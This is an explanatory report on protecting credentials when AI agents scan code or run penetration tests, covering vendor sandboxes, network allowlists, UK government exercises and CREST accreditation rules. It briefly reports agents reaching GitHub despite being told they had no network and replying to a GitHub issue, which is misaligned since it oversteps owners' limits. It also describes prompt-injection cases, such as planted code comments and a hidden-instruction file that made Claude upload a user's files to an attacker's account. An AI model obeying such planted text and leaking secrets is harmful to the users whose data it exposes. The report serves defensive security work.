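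A container or virtual machine can leave out the other files. Anthropic recommends running the whole Claude Code process in one if the user wants a single boundary around everything. Its desktop product Claude Cowork runs the agent's code in a virtual machine that can access only the folders the user has shared, while login details stay in the computer's own password store. Anthropic warns that a symbolic link in a shared folder can point outside it, so software must follow the link before checking whether the path is allowed.

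None of these limits stops the agent from seeing a password in the code under review, because any file it has to read may contain one.

### The environments that Anthropic and OpenAI document

Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code*, published in May 2026, recommends opening the network only while the assessor downloads the project's dependencies, builds the project and runs its tests. The assessor then saves a snapshot, removes network access and starts every scan from the snapshot. During scans, a local proxy allows traffic only to the model provider. Anthropic considers a container sufficient for an agent that only reads code, but recommends a virtual machine for running the target and any trial attacks on it. It also says never to make credentials available to the agent.

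Codex cloud, which runs on OpenAI's servers, follows a similar sequence. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, setup scripts have internet access and can use the customer's secrets, for example to download a private package. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent's internet access is off by default.

This protection can fail in two ways. Codex has separate settings for "secrets" and "environment variables", and environment variables remain available throughout the task, so a customer who enters a password as an environment variable gives it to the agent. OpenAI also explains that a setup script can preserve a variable by writing it to a startup file. A secret saved this way would still be on disk when the agent started. Codex keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and colleagues on a business plan share that copy, so their agents could read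 the secret too.

| Environment | Access to files | Network by default | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's command sandbox | Commands can read most of the computer and write mainly to the project | Closed until someone approves a domain | Readable unless the user lists them |
| Codex on a developer's machine | Commands can write mainly to the project | Closed | Readable in any file Codex can open |
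| Codex cloud | A container with a copy of the repository | Open during setup, closed for the agent | Present only during setup, unless a script saves them |
| Claude Code on the web | A separate virtual machine for each session | Limited | A proxy handles the login, and the sandbox holds a restricted credential |
| Anthropic's advice for scanning | A container, or a virtual machine for running attacks | Open during setup, then only the model provider | None |

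The row for Codex on a developer's machine is based on OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, and the row for Claude Code on the web is based on Anthropic's documentation from October 2025. For agents that run in a customer's own environment, OpenAI warns that code the agent writes can read the key that connects the environment to OpenAI. The key only makes that connection, and OpenAI tells customers to keep more powerful keys elsewhere.

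### One request and an allowlist

An allowlist names the only network addresses a machine may contact. Suppose the agent reviewing the company's web application has read the database password, and a comment planted in the code contains instructions to send the password to a stranger's server. The agent writes a command to do so, and Claude Code runs the command in its sandbox.

1. The command has no direct connection to the network. It can reach only a proxy, which Claude Code runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox.
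2. The command asks the proxy to connect to the stranger's server.
3. The proxy compares the server's name with the allowed domains and finds no match.
4. Depending on the settings, Claude Code asks the user or a second model whether to allow the connection, or the proxy refuses it at once.
5. If the answer is no, the command fails and the stranger receives nothing.

A strict setting removes the question at step 4. Without it, choosing "Yes, and don't ask again" also opens the domain to future sessions. In Claude Code's most permissive mode, which skips permission prompts, the proxy allows unlisted domains unless the strict setting or an administrator's equivalent is on.

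If the name is on the list, the proxy looks up its numeric address. It refuses addresses on the machine itself and the special address from which cloud servers obtain their credentials. Otherwise, it forwards the encrypted traffic without reading it, so it can identify the site the command contacted but not the account, the page or the data sent. A sandbox has to control name lookups as well as connections, because the requested name can carry data to an outside server.

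Local Codex needs two settings to limit network access to an allowlist of domains. One turns on network access, and the other restricts it to the listed domains. If a user turns on only the first, commands have unrestricted network access.

These limits also don't cover every tool. Claude Code's web-fetching tool follows its own permission rules, so it may be able to reach a domain that is blocked for commands. A firewall around the whole container or virtual machine covers both the tool and the commands.

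### Permitted addresses that can carry a secret

The stranger did not receive the database password, but the model provider had already received it in request 4. An allowlist can't block that request without stopping the agent, and even Anthropic's strictest arrangement for scanning leaves the provider's address open. Moving the sandbox doesn't keep the password from the provider either. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic lets customers run an agent's tools on their own infrastructure, but Anthropic's servers still manage the context.

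An attacker can also steal files through the model provider's own address. An outside researcher showed Anthropic an attack on Claude Cowork in which a file in the user's shared folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's Anthropic API key. Claude read other files in the folder and used that key to upload them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because api.anthropic.com was on its list of permitted addresses.

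Anthropic now calls an allowlist a "capability grant", because allowing a domain allows everything anyone can do there. It fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that inspects requests to Anthropic and rejects any without the session's own token. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program.

Code platforms are harder to secure because they publish what people send them. The GitHub review agents leaked keys through ordinary comments, and Anthropic warns that allowing github.com can let data out. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* lists github.com, gitlab.com and several registries where anyone can publish a package under "Common dependencies", a preset list for Codex cloud. PromptArmor, a security vendor, says researchers have demonstrated methods of getting data out through this list that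 still work.

OpenAI lets customers restrict the agent to web requests that normally only read data. This blocks ordinary comments and uploads, but a read request can still carry data out in its address, as in Meged's attack through Hugging Face's download counters. Removing the agent's own GitHub token is not enough either, because planted text can give the agent the attacker's token, as the file in the Cowork attack did.

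For most code reviews, the assessor can download the repository during setup and then remove the code platform from the list of allowed addresses. If the agent's findings need to appear on the platform, a separate job can post them, as in the divided GitHub workflow.

### What stops working

Blocking network access disrupts ordinary work such as package downloads, which fail until someone allows the right domains. OpenAI says that finding those domains may take "some trial and error". NVIDIA still recommends requiring manual approval for outgoing connections, except those to known-good locations, because developers' machines hold so many secrets.

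A better remedy for missing packages is to download them during setup and keep a local copy. The assessor should also pin each package to the version in production. One team told Anthropic that its agent had reported a flaw in a library version that the company did not run. The agent had downloaded that older version itself. An engineer found the mistake by reading the transcript, and the team now builds containers with the same versions as production.

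If an agent needs documentation that it can't fetch, the assessor can save the relevant manuals with the project. Codex by default searches a store of web pages that OpenAI maintains instead of visiting live sites, which reduces the agent's contact with planted text. The search terms presumably still reach OpenAI, so they should not contain a client's secrets.

The database test at step 12 would probably fail in Claude Code's sandbox even if the database were on the allowlist. Most database programs connect directly instead of through the proxy, which is the only route out of the sandbox. Anthropic suggests running such a command outside the sandbox, with a prompt for approval each time. But the command then has the user's full access, and if it runs a script in the project folder, the agent may have edited that script. A virtual machine whose firewall permits only the test database and the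 model provider would be safer.

When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may also ask to retry it outside. If the user has already approved that command permanently, the retry runs without a prompt, so an approval that seemed harmless inside the sandbox can let the command run outside it. For unattended work, assessors should use the setting that disables these retries.

Isolation can also hide an agent from the owner's security team. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their monitoring software could not see inside its virtual machine. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can collect afterwards, but concedes that these are no substitute for live monitoring.

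However, Anthropic says its sandbox cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%, because most commands inside it need no approval.

### A test with a planted secret

Owners can be wrong about the limits they set. One team working with Anthropic told the model it had no network access, but the model found it could download from GitHub. During another team's scan, an agent replied to a GitHub issue. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured test environments had let its models reach real organisations.

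A planted secret, like the fake credentials in the SkillsMP study, shows whether the limits work. egghead's *Protect Secrets from Being Read by Claude Code*, a short lesson for developers, puts a joke sentence in a .env file, adds a deny rule and asks Claude to read the file. This tests only one way of reaching the secret, and if the model refuses on its own, the rule could seem to work even if it doesn't. A fuller test has five steps.

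1. Invent several unique values that open nothing. Put one in the project's .env file, one in a file outside the project and one in an environment variable. Make some look like API keys and others like ordinary passwords, in case a filter catches only one kind.
2. Confirm that the agent can read them before the limits are on. Otherwise a misspelled path could pass for a successful block.
3. Turn the limits on and try each value through the built-in file tool, a shell command and a small program in the project.
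4. From inside the sandbox, try to send a value to a server that the tester controls and has not put on the allowlist. Then check which permitted sites would accept it.
5. Search the requests to the model provider, the local transcripts and the server's log for every value.

Codex has a command that runs a chosen program in its sandbox without involving the model, so the model's behavior can't affect the result. In Claude Code, the tester should ask Claude to run each command, because commands typed at Claude Code's shell prompt usually run outside the sandbox. The tester should also decline any offer to retry a command outside the sandbox. For step 5, a recording proxy like the one Roleke used can capture what is sent to the provider.

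The planted values can stay in place during the real assessment. After staff discussed a working attack prompt, Anthropic similarly added a marker to the conversation so that it would notice if an internal agent picked up the text. If a planted value appears in a request during an assessment, any real secret stored in the same place may have left by the same route, and its owner should rotate it.

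## UK government scans of public code and test systems

Besides restricting where an agent can look, an owner can give it material that holds few secrets. Two British government teams did this in 2026. One had AI models read code that the government had already published, and the other had them attack a copy of a research platform that held no real data.

### Public code from nine organisations

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes the first exercise. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It held weekly hackathons for a month, in which teams from nine government organisations used leading AI models to scan public repositories.

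The UK government encourages its departments to publish new source code unless they have a specific reason not to. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre reasoned that published code had already passed extensive checks, so departments could send it to model providers with little further review. This let them start quickly.

The teams built their own tools. One tool passed each repository through six AI agents in turn, called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. Each agent challenged the previous agent's work. In one case, an agent lowered a flaw's rating after finding a backup mechanism. A team member then checked every line and confirmed whether the flaw was exposed.

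A second team ran conventional scanners, including Gitleaks, and ranked the results. A model then investigated those results in the source code, other agents tried to combine separate flaws into a complete attack, and a final stage checked whether each finding was valid. If the results included secrets found by Gitleaks, those secrets should have been masked before the results reached the model, but the centre doesn't describe that step.

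Another department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five Claude skills, so that different people could repeat the same review. The public-code argument doesn't automatically cover these skills, because the provider receives their instructions along with the code, and instructions based on an internal audit may mention systems that the department has never described in public.

The teams reported 407 findings and spent £13,000 on tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. That is about £32 per finding, not counting staff time. Some findings were already known and covered by other protections. The departments fixed all the critical findings and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

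### A flaw that endangered secrets outside the code

One critical flaw was in an old GitHub Actions workflow in a repository that supports a major digital service. Anyone could start a chain of workflows by posting a specially structured comment on an open pull request. The workflow copied text from the comment into its deployment settings, and a later step executed that text. A stranger could therefore run code on the runner and try to steal its secrets, including a GitHub token.

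GitHub's protections for pull requests from unknown contributors did not apply because a comment had started the workflow. The GitHub review agents also left keys open to attack through strangers' comments, but here the attacker did not need to trick an AI model.

A model could find this flaw by reading the workflow file. Workflow files normally refer to secrets by name, and GitHub supplies the values only when the workflow runs, so the model can report that a token is in danger without the provider receiving it. For flaws of this kind, the assessor loses very little by scanning the code apart from the running system.

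### A credential left on GitHub for 18 months

The argument for public code depends on someone removing the secrets before publication. Kobie (2026), in *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*, reports that the Planning Inspectorate, which handles planning appeals in England, left a credential for Microsoft's login service in public code on GitHub for 18 months.

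Chris Nesbitt-Smith of the security firm ControlPlane used Claude models to look for flaws in public-sector code. ControlPlane scanned 349 codebases from 33 organisations and found problems in two-thirds of them. That share includes vulnerabilities of all kinds as well as leaked credentials, so it doesn't show how often checks before publication miss credentials.

ControlPlane used one request to confirm that the Inspectorate's credential still worked. The credential gave access to every document collection in the organisation's SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system.

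If a model read that credential during a scan, its provider would have received a working secret. This would have added little to the danger, because anyone on the internet could already have read it. The Inspectorate needed to replace the credential whether or not a model had seen it, and a scan that alerted it to the problem would have done more good than harm. In this respect, the government's reasoning holds even where its assumption is wrong.

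An instruction to scan only public code is not enough, because an agent with network access could use the credential to log in to SharePoint and open documents that nobody had cleared for publication. Their contents would then enter the agent's context. The department should also block the agent's network access to everything except the model provider, as Anthropic advises for scans.

A department could also run a secret scanner on its own machines and revoke any credentials it finds before any model reads the code. The second hackathon team already ran Gitleaks first, so it would only have had to pause to revoke credentials before the model stage. Gitleaks misses many ordinary passwords, so some would still reach the provider. But the department had already published those passwords, and the model might detect them.

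### Public code can produce confidential findings

The hackathons examined code that was already public, but they produced 407 findings that were not, and the model provider also has a copy of those findings. A report that explains how to combine three small flaws to bypass a login is useful to an attacker until the department fixes them.

A list of flaws that experts have already checked deserves more protection than the raw output of a scan, because it saves an attacker the work of checking. Attackers can scan the same code themselves. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre acknowledges that they can exploit its openness, and £13,000 is not much money for a criminal group. But tokens were probably the cheaper part of the work, since the teams found that agents produced possible flaws far faster than people could check them.

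Departments should therefore keep findings out of public issues until they have fixed the flaws. Anyone can read a change in a public repository and work out what it repairs, so a department should update the running service at about the same time as it publishes the fix. If the finding is a leaked credential, the department should revoke the credential before deleting it from the code.

### A copy of AISI's research platform

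The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, instead used a staging environment. Developers use this separate copy of a system to try out changes before applying them to the live system, called production. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes two weeks of tests on a staging copy of the institute's internal research platform, which runs on AWS. The copy was completely independent of production and contained no real data.

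The engineers assumed that an attacker already had an ordinary researcher's access to one of the platform's virtual machines. The attacker wanted to gain more permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. The engineers used three methods.

| Method | What the model worked on | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code review | A private repository | Started it with little effort, then spent a long time checking the reports | The most findings rated high or critical, many of them exaggerated or not exploitable |
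| Automated probing | The staging system, with an ordinary researcher's access | Built the test with Inspect, AISI's software for evaluating models | A hidden route to other users' data |
| Guided attack | The staging system | Approved every action and followed the best leads by hand | The same weakness in how the environment was isolated |

The route to other users' data had five steps and needed no mistake by the victim. AISI's engineers could follow it once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project cost less than £1,000.

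Source code review looked like the cheapest method at first but took the most staff time, because only experienced engineers could tell which reports described real problems. Some of the supposed flaws were deliberate choices, and others were already handled elsewhere in the code. This also matters for protecting secrets, because the method that gave the least reliable results was the one that exposed private source code to a model.

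A person controlled the guided attack, but whoever approves an action does so before seeing its output. A researcher might approve a harmless-looking request to list some settings and find a password in the reply only after the provider has received it. Approval can keep an agent from damaging a system, but keeping secrets from the provider also requires filtering the output.

### What a staging copy may still contain

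A staging copy without real data protects the people whose records are in the production system. It also protects users from disruption, and AISI reports no disruption. Both protections hold regardless of how the model behaves or whether a filter recognises a password.

The staging copy still needs working credentials because its programs have to log in to a database and to cloud services. AISI's agents explicitly aimed to steal credentials. If the staging and production environments are truly separate, a stolen staging login gives access only to the copy.

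Not every organisation keeps its test and production secrets separate. Developers may copy a settings file from production and replace the customer database but leave the key for an email or payment service. The agent would then have access to a production secret in the test environment. Before a test, the owner should compare the secrets in both environments and replace any that appear in both. Afterwards the owner can revoke all the test environment's credentials without working out which ones the agent saw, and nobody outside the development team should notice.

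Private source code is harder to protect than customer records because the staging and production versions are usually almost the same. Removing customer records doesn't remove a password that a developer wrote into the code. AISI used a commercially available coding agent for its code review, but doesn't say which company received the code or how long that company could keep it. AISI works closely with AI developers, so it may have got better terms than an ordinary customer would.

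AISI says the findings applied equally to its production environment, which is why the exercise was worthwhile. For the same reason, a leaked description of the five-step attack would have been dangerous until the engineers fixed the flaw, even though nobody had attacked production.

### What the monitoring noticed

The staging environment had the same detection systems as production, so the exercise also tested those systems. A basic commercial alerting system did not flag any of the agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which combined scans of the cloud environment with sensors on its machines, flagged repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

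Both of those signs appear when an agent tries to use credentials or reach something new. An agent that opens a settings file and sends it to the model provider shows neither sign, because it is expected to read files and the provider is an approved destination. AISI doesn't report testing for that kind of disclosure. An owner could detect it by planting secrets and recording outgoing traffic with a proxy.

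### The NCSC's ten questions

AISI advises other organisations to consult NCSC's *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* (2026), published on 11 May. According to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the guidance covers information leakage, sandboxing, access to production systems, the permissions given to models, data retention and legal compliance. For organisations that use hosted models, it also covers where those models are and which countries' laws apply.

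The two exercises deal with some of these concerns much better than others.

| Concern | Public-code scans | Staging test |
|---|---|---|
| Information leakage | The code was already public, but the findings were new | No real data, but one method used private source code |
| Permissions | Reading public code needs no special access | An ordinary researcher's access, or approval of each action |
| Production access | Not needed to read the code | A separate copy |
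| Retention | No terms published | No terms published |
| Jurisdiction | No details published | No details published |

Choosing the right material addresses the first three concerns fairly well. The last two concerns depend on the provider and its contract. These two matter little for code that anyone can download, but they matter for unfixed flaws and for AISI's private repository.

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre found that many models near the frontier scan code about equally well if people design the process carefully. A department could then choose among them by how long and where each provider keeps data, instead of by small differences in skill. The choice may be narrower for attacks on a live system, since only the most capable models in AISI's tests chained several flaws together.

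Jurisdiction can also affect whether a model remains available. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported in June 2026 that a new US export ban had blocked non-American users from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and that the effect on the British scans was unclear. A team forced to change models mid-assessment has to settle the terms for its data again, ideally before sending the new provider anything.

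The NCSC warns that looking for flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them. It wants organisations to deal first with flaws that attackers can use. Digital Watch reports the agency's comparison: more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2025, while a US government catalogue newly listed about 400 as exploited. By that standard, a working password in a public file is a high priority because an intruder can log in with it, even though it would normally have no CVE number.

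### Advice from Switzerland and New Zealand

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre published *Use of AI in vulnerability management* on 1 May 2026, after a growing number of enquiries from public bodies, businesses and the public. It recommends keeping systems up to date, controlling access, making staff aware of threats and reviewing security measures regularly.

This advice is sound for an organisation that expects attackers to use AI. It is less useful to one that wants to use AI itself, because it doesn't cover what a model provider receives, how long the provider keeps it or whether the agent should work on a test system. A Swiss office could follow all the advice and still send its passwords abroad when it scans its code.

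New Zealand NCSC's *Frontier AI* (2026), published on 18 June, is closer to the British guidance. It recommends a sandbox, a service account with only the permissions the AI needs, and ideally access only to a testing or development environment. AISI's probing fits these recommendations well because it used a staging copy and an ordinary researcher's access. *Frontier AI* also warns that a hosted AI service may send source code and other sensitive information to the vendor, which applies to AISI's other method, the review of a private repository.

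### From public code to closed code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre planned a second phase with more departments, more models and code that the government has not published. The argument that made the first phase easy doesn't apply to unpublished code, because nobody has checked it for publication and the model provider might be the first outsider to see a password in it.

On 12 October 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for artificial intelligence, gave Parliament combined results for two pilot programmes in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026). The programmes had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 repositories belonging to 18 departments. Narayan also announced an urgent extension of the work. He did not say how many of the repositories were closed, which companies' models had read them or what the departments had done to protect any secrets in them.

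*UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*, a Reuters report published by CNA, gives the pilot's name as Project Dromos and adds that the government is providing another £24 million to expand AI-powered defences. A government spokesperson said that departments had fixed every critical weakness and found no sign that anyone had exploited one. This is reassuring about the flaws, but it doesn't show whether the scans themselves sent working credentials to a provider. That would not count as exploiting a flaw, and a department might never notice it.

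If the 1,352 vulnerabilities include the 407 from the hackathons, the other 945 came from the remaining work. Some or all of those 945 could also have been in public code, so the totals can't show how well the method works on closed repositories.

A department could apply part of the public-code argument to a closed repository by preparing the code as if for publication. Its staff would run the usual checks, revoke any secrets they found and give the model a copy without the change history. They would still need a reason to trust the provider with the code itself, and they should expect the checks to miss something, as they did at the Planning Inspectorate. But if the department had agreed retention terms before the scan, a missed password would go to one company under contract instead of to everyone on the internet.

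## CREST's data rules for penetration testers

A government department that scans its own code can choose the model provider and negotiate the terms, but an organisation that hires a testing firm has less control because the firm picks the AI tools and usually runs them on its own machines. CREST, a not-for-profit body that accredits security testing firms, has begun to set rules for how these firms use AI. It was founded in 2006 and has over 500 member companies, according to Security World Market's *CREST launches additional cyber security AI standard*.

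CREST added two sections to its standards on 28 July 2026 (Simpson, 2026). Domain 7, on responsible AI use, is part of the general requirements for all companies CREST accredits. Annex B, on AI-enabled penetration testing, is an optional part of the penetration testing standard. Both cover AI that the tester uses. A separate accreditation for firms that test their clients' AI systems followed in August, according to Compare the Cloud's *Ten firms earn first CREST accreditation for AI-enabled penetration testing*.

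CREST emails the full standards to anyone who fills in a form (CREST, *Our Accreditation Standards*). Kucinic goes through each requirement in *How Does Packetlabs Make its AI Use Clear to Clients?* He is vice-president of operations at Packetlabs, a Canadian testing firm that holds the new accreditation. His article is partly an advertisement, and his paraphrases may be looser than the standards' wording.

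### When AI use counts as material

Domain 7 applies where a firm's use of AI could affect client confidentiality, the service, what the client receives, legal duties or professional judgement. According to Kucinic, CREST treats AI use as material whenever the AI processes, generates or summarises client information, credentials, logs, screenshots, source code, evidence of vulnerabilities or details of the client's environment.

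The definition of material use of AI, as Kucinic gives it, covers much more than an agent attacking a server. It includes a consultant asking a chatbot to shorten a long log or polish a paragraph of the report. It doesn't depend on where the model runs, so a local model counts too. A prompt with placeholders for the passwords presumably also counts, since the rest of the text still comes from the client.

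A firm that makes material use of AI needs documented controls, a policy on approved tools, restrictions on unapproved ones, oversight, and staff who understand the tools' weaknesses. If a consultant pastes a client's logs into a personal chatbot account, the firm could have a problem with its accreditation. But Domain 7, as Kucinic describes it, does not forbid a firm from sending a client's password to a model provider. The firm must decide how to handle such data and be able to show that it follows that decision.

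### The six requirements of Annex B

| Requirement | What the firm must do, according to Kucinic | How it could apply to a password the tester finds |
|---|---|---|
| PT-AI.1 Methodology | Define where AI fits in, with qualified people responsible for the outcome | The method states whether a model reads raw tool output |
| PT-AI.2 Scope and authorisation | Keep AI-assisted work within the approved scope | The agent may not try the password on a system outside the scope |
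| PT-AI.3 Client data | Control confidentiality, storage, processing and jurisdiction | The firm knows who receives the password, and where |
| PT-AI.4 Offensive content | Prevent unsafe or uncontrolled use of AI-written attacks on production systems | A tester reads a script containing the password before running it |
| PT-AI.5 Findings | Leave validation, severity and priority to qualified testers | A person decides how serious the exposed password is |
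| PT-AI.6 Reports and repairs | Have an expert review everything before the client gets it | The reviewer removes the password from the report |

PT-AI.3, which Kucinic describes in two sentences, is the requirement that applies most directly to secrets. The firm has to show appropriate controls over any client data in its AI-enabled work. For the database password in the earlier example, confidentiality concerns who can read the copies. Storage concerns how many copies there are and how long they last, including the transcript on the tester's laptop. Processing happens when the model reads the password, even if nobody stores it afterwards. Jurisdiction concerns the country where each of these happens.

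The word "appropriate" allows very different practices. One firm could replace the password with a placeholder before the prompt leaves its machine, while another could send the password to a provider under a strict contract. Both might satisfy an assessor, so a client can't tell from the accreditation whether a provider will receive the password.

CREST publishes its nine AI principles in full. Principle 6 covers prompts and outputs as well as client data, so a password in a prompt deserves the same care as the file it came from. Under principle 8, firms identify the outside AI providers they depend on and tell clients about those that may affect the handling of their data. Under principle 5, firms tell clients whether their data may be used to train models and whether it may leave the agreed jurisdictions. This is a duty to disclose and to keep to what was agreed, so a firm that trained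 a model on client data could still comply if the client had accepted it, perhaps in a long contract.

Annex B also excludes fully autonomous offensive AI, according to Kucinic, so a client can't rely on this accreditation to cover a test that an agent runs by itself overnight. Human supervision also gives secrets only limited protection. At a CREST round table in Abu Dhabi in February 2026, one participant said, "The AI guard rail is me." A person can refuse a command that looks dangerous but, as in AISI's guided attack, has to approve each command before seeing whether its output contains a password.

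### The survey and the first ten firms

CREST surveyed 62 security providers in 19 countries before it wrote the rules. *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing* (Jones, 2026) reports that 69% used AI in penetration testing, 76% had increased their use over the past year, and 85% expected clients to ask about it. The first two figures can't both describe AI use in penetration testing among all the firms, since more firms would then have increased their use than used AI at all. The 76% may be a share of only the firms that used AI, in which case about 52% of all the firms had increased their use.

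Most firms used AI for text-heavy work. CREST found that 47% used it for reporting, 44% for vulnerability scanning and listing what is on a network, and 9%, which would be five or six firms, for autonomous testing by agents. Reporting may be less safe than it sounds, because a draft report gathers the evidence from the whole test in one document. Jones adds that testers do such work with general-purpose models like ChatGPT and Gemini. She doesn't say whether they use business or consumer accounts, so the survey can't show how much client data was sent to outside services under weak data protection terms.

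The sample is small and consists of CREST-accredited organisations, as Simpson (2026) notes in the press release of 31 March. It may not represent testers outside such bodies. A larger survey of individual practitioners supports the same conclusion. It found that 61% use AI in red team work (simulated attacks on an organisation), according to *SEC536*, a course description from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation.

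Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first accredited firms as Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. They make up about 2% of CREST's membership, but more than 50 members had begun the accreditation process by the launch. A client who hires one of the other members can expect it to know about Domain 7, but should ask whether CREST has assessed it on that domain yet.

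The assessments went quickly. No firm had the accreditation on 28 July, and ImmuniWeb (2026) announced its own on 9 September, describing a thorough check of its technology, people and processes. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, had wanted speed, and told Infosecurity Magazine for *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that the scheme would mean less if members took several more months to qualify. Firms also helped to shape the rules. CREST's *Helping shape the future of AI in cybersecurity* lists William Wright of Closed Door Security, one of the ten firms, among the contributors to the AI working group that developed the standards. Trade bodies often write standards this way because their members know the work, but clients had less say in these rules than testers did.

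### Packetlabs' terms, applied to one password

Packetlabs writes its AI commitments into the statement of work, the document that sets out what a tester will do for a client. This makes them easier to enforce than commitments published on a website.

| Commitment | What it settles | What a client would still need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved AI tools, with no personal accounts or consumer services | A consultant may not paste a log into a private chatbot account | Which tools, and which company runs the model behind each |
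| AI processing stays in the agreed region | Canadian clients' data stays in Canada, and US clients' data in approved US regions | Whether anyone outside the region can read it |
| No training of outside models on client data | The provider may not use the password to improve a model | How long the provider keeps it |
| No AI processing if the region's terms can't be met | The software may not switch to another country when a service is busy | Which setting enforces this |
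| People check all AI output | A model can't decide alone that something is a finding | What the model received before the check |
| A fully manual test on request | No AI-enabled tools in the engagement | The new price, and whether the ban covers report writing |

Suppose a Canadian company hires Packetlabs on these terms, and a tester finds the configuration file with the database password. The tester may give the file to an approved AI tool that runs in Canada. If that tool fails, the tester can't send the file to an American server instead. Kucinic writes that then "the AI-assisted activity does not occur", and a person continues the work manually.

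The rule against switching is the most useful part of these terms, and probably the easiest to break by accident. Cloud services often move work between regions to cope with demand, and AWS's security agent may process prompts outside the customer's region. A promise in the statement of work doesn't change the software's default settings, so the testing firm has to turn this routing off and check that requests fail rather than get rerouted when the local service is down.

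When the Canadian service is working normally, the provider receives the password without anyone breaching the contract. In *What CREST’s New Accreditation Means for Cybersecurity*, Kucinic advises clients to ask what should stay out of AI systems altogether. His published list of commitments has no such category, so a client who wants passwords kept out has to add one.

The manual test keeps the password from any model provider, but Packetlabs revises the scope and quote first, which is fair because manual testing takes longer. A client with one very sensitive system could ask for manual testing on that system and accept AI on the others.

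### Retention, training, location and subcontractors

Clients often ask a testing firm whether its AI is "private". A useful answer must cover four things, because a provider can do well on one and badly on another.

Training on client data gets the most attention, but a provider that doesn't do it may still store every request. An intruder who gains access to those requests can then read any passwords in them. The promise not to train should also bind the testing firm and any company that supplies its tools, since either could be training its own model.

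Retention is how long a provider keeps a copy of the data. A customer with a zero-retention contract with OpenAI must also avoid features that store conversations, and Codex avoided them. A Claude Code feedback report sends Anthropic the whole conversation, even if the firm's managers thought they had agreed otherwise. Testers should therefore check whether a zero-retention promise covers each feature they use, and switch off feedback reports.

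A client should also ask whether a provider keeps requests longer when its misuse checks flag them. A penetration test is an authorized attack, so its prompts could easily be flagged, including those that contain passwords.

Changing a secret usually limits the danger sooner than deleting the stored copy does. Suppose a provider receives the database password on day 2 of a test and keeps requests for 30 days. If the client changes the password on day 10, the stored copy is usable for eight days, and the remaining 22 days of storage hardly matter. If the client doesn't change it, the copy is dangerous for the full 30 days, and for longer if someone steals it before it is deleted. Source code and unfixed flaws can't be changed this way, so the retention period matters a great deal for them.

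Data can be stored in one place and processed in another, so a contract that covers only storage allows the model to run anywhere. Even a server in the right country may belong to a foreign company, which may be subject to the courts of its home country.

Subcontractors are the hardest for a client to identify. At the Abu Dhabi round table, testers named thin products built on somebody else's model, weak audit trails and unclear liability as risks. A client may hire a testing firm that rents a platform, which calls a model through a cloud company such as Microsoft. Each company can keep its own logs, so the client needs the first three answers from all of them.

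### What accountability adds

Under these rules, a testing firm must know which AI tools its consultants use and tell the client. This requirement is useful because a client can put a firewall around its own servers but rarely controls a consultant's laptop. A contract may be the only way to stop consultants from using personal chatbot accounts during the test.

CREST can also act against a firm that breaks the rules. Its AI charter, which more than 100 organisations have signed, is voluntary, but Benson points out that the accreditation is tied to CREST's complaints and discipline processes. CREST's *Code of Conduct* (2024) includes what a company wrote in its accreditation application in the conduct expected of it. A firm that described strict controls to CREST and then ignored them would breach both the code and its contract.

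Enforcing these rules depends on someone discovering a breach. The client normally sees the report but not the prompts, and a provider that received a password it shouldn't have would have no reason to notice. Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tells organisations that use AI not to rely solely on a provider's audits, and the same caution applies to a client relying on a tester's certificate. The client could plant a fake password in the test system and then ask the firm to show what its tools sent.

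Accreditation may also change a firm's documents more than its work. Kucinic says the new rules changed how Packetlabs records its practices rather than how it performs assessments, although he also lists direct supervision of AI-assisted testing and manual checks of its output as added controls. Packetlabs may already have been careful, but its accreditation is weak evidence that the rules have kept any client's secret from a provider.

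Good contract terms reduce the risks of sending a secret to a model provider and establish whom the client can hold responsible, but the provider's staff may still be able to reach the secret, and a breach there could expose it. A contract protects secrets better if it requires testers to remove them before sending anything to a model, and also sets retention and training terms for any that they miss.

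### Points to settle before work starts

The client's rules for its own staff are a good starting point. *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard from the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, requires engineers to keep sensitive, personal and classified data out of AI tools, apart from explicit exceptions. An organisation with such a rule should not hire a tester whose usual method breaks it. The client and the tester can then agree on the data rules in writing.

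1. What the AI may read. Secrets stay out unless local software has replaced them, and the client lists any exceptions.
2. Which products, account types and companies will receive data. A change of provider needs the client's agreement first.
3. Where each company stores and processes the data. If an approved service is unavailable, a person does the work or the work waits.
4. When each copy goes. This includes the provider's logs and the tester's transcripts, screenshots and draft reports, and the tester confirms deletion.
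5. Training. Nobody in the chain trains a model on the client's data, and feedback reports are off.
6. Which discovered secrets the tester may try, and on which systems. Scanners make no live checks beyond that list.
7. What evidence the tester keeps. A record of each AI request, with secrets masked, lets the client check points 1 to 3.
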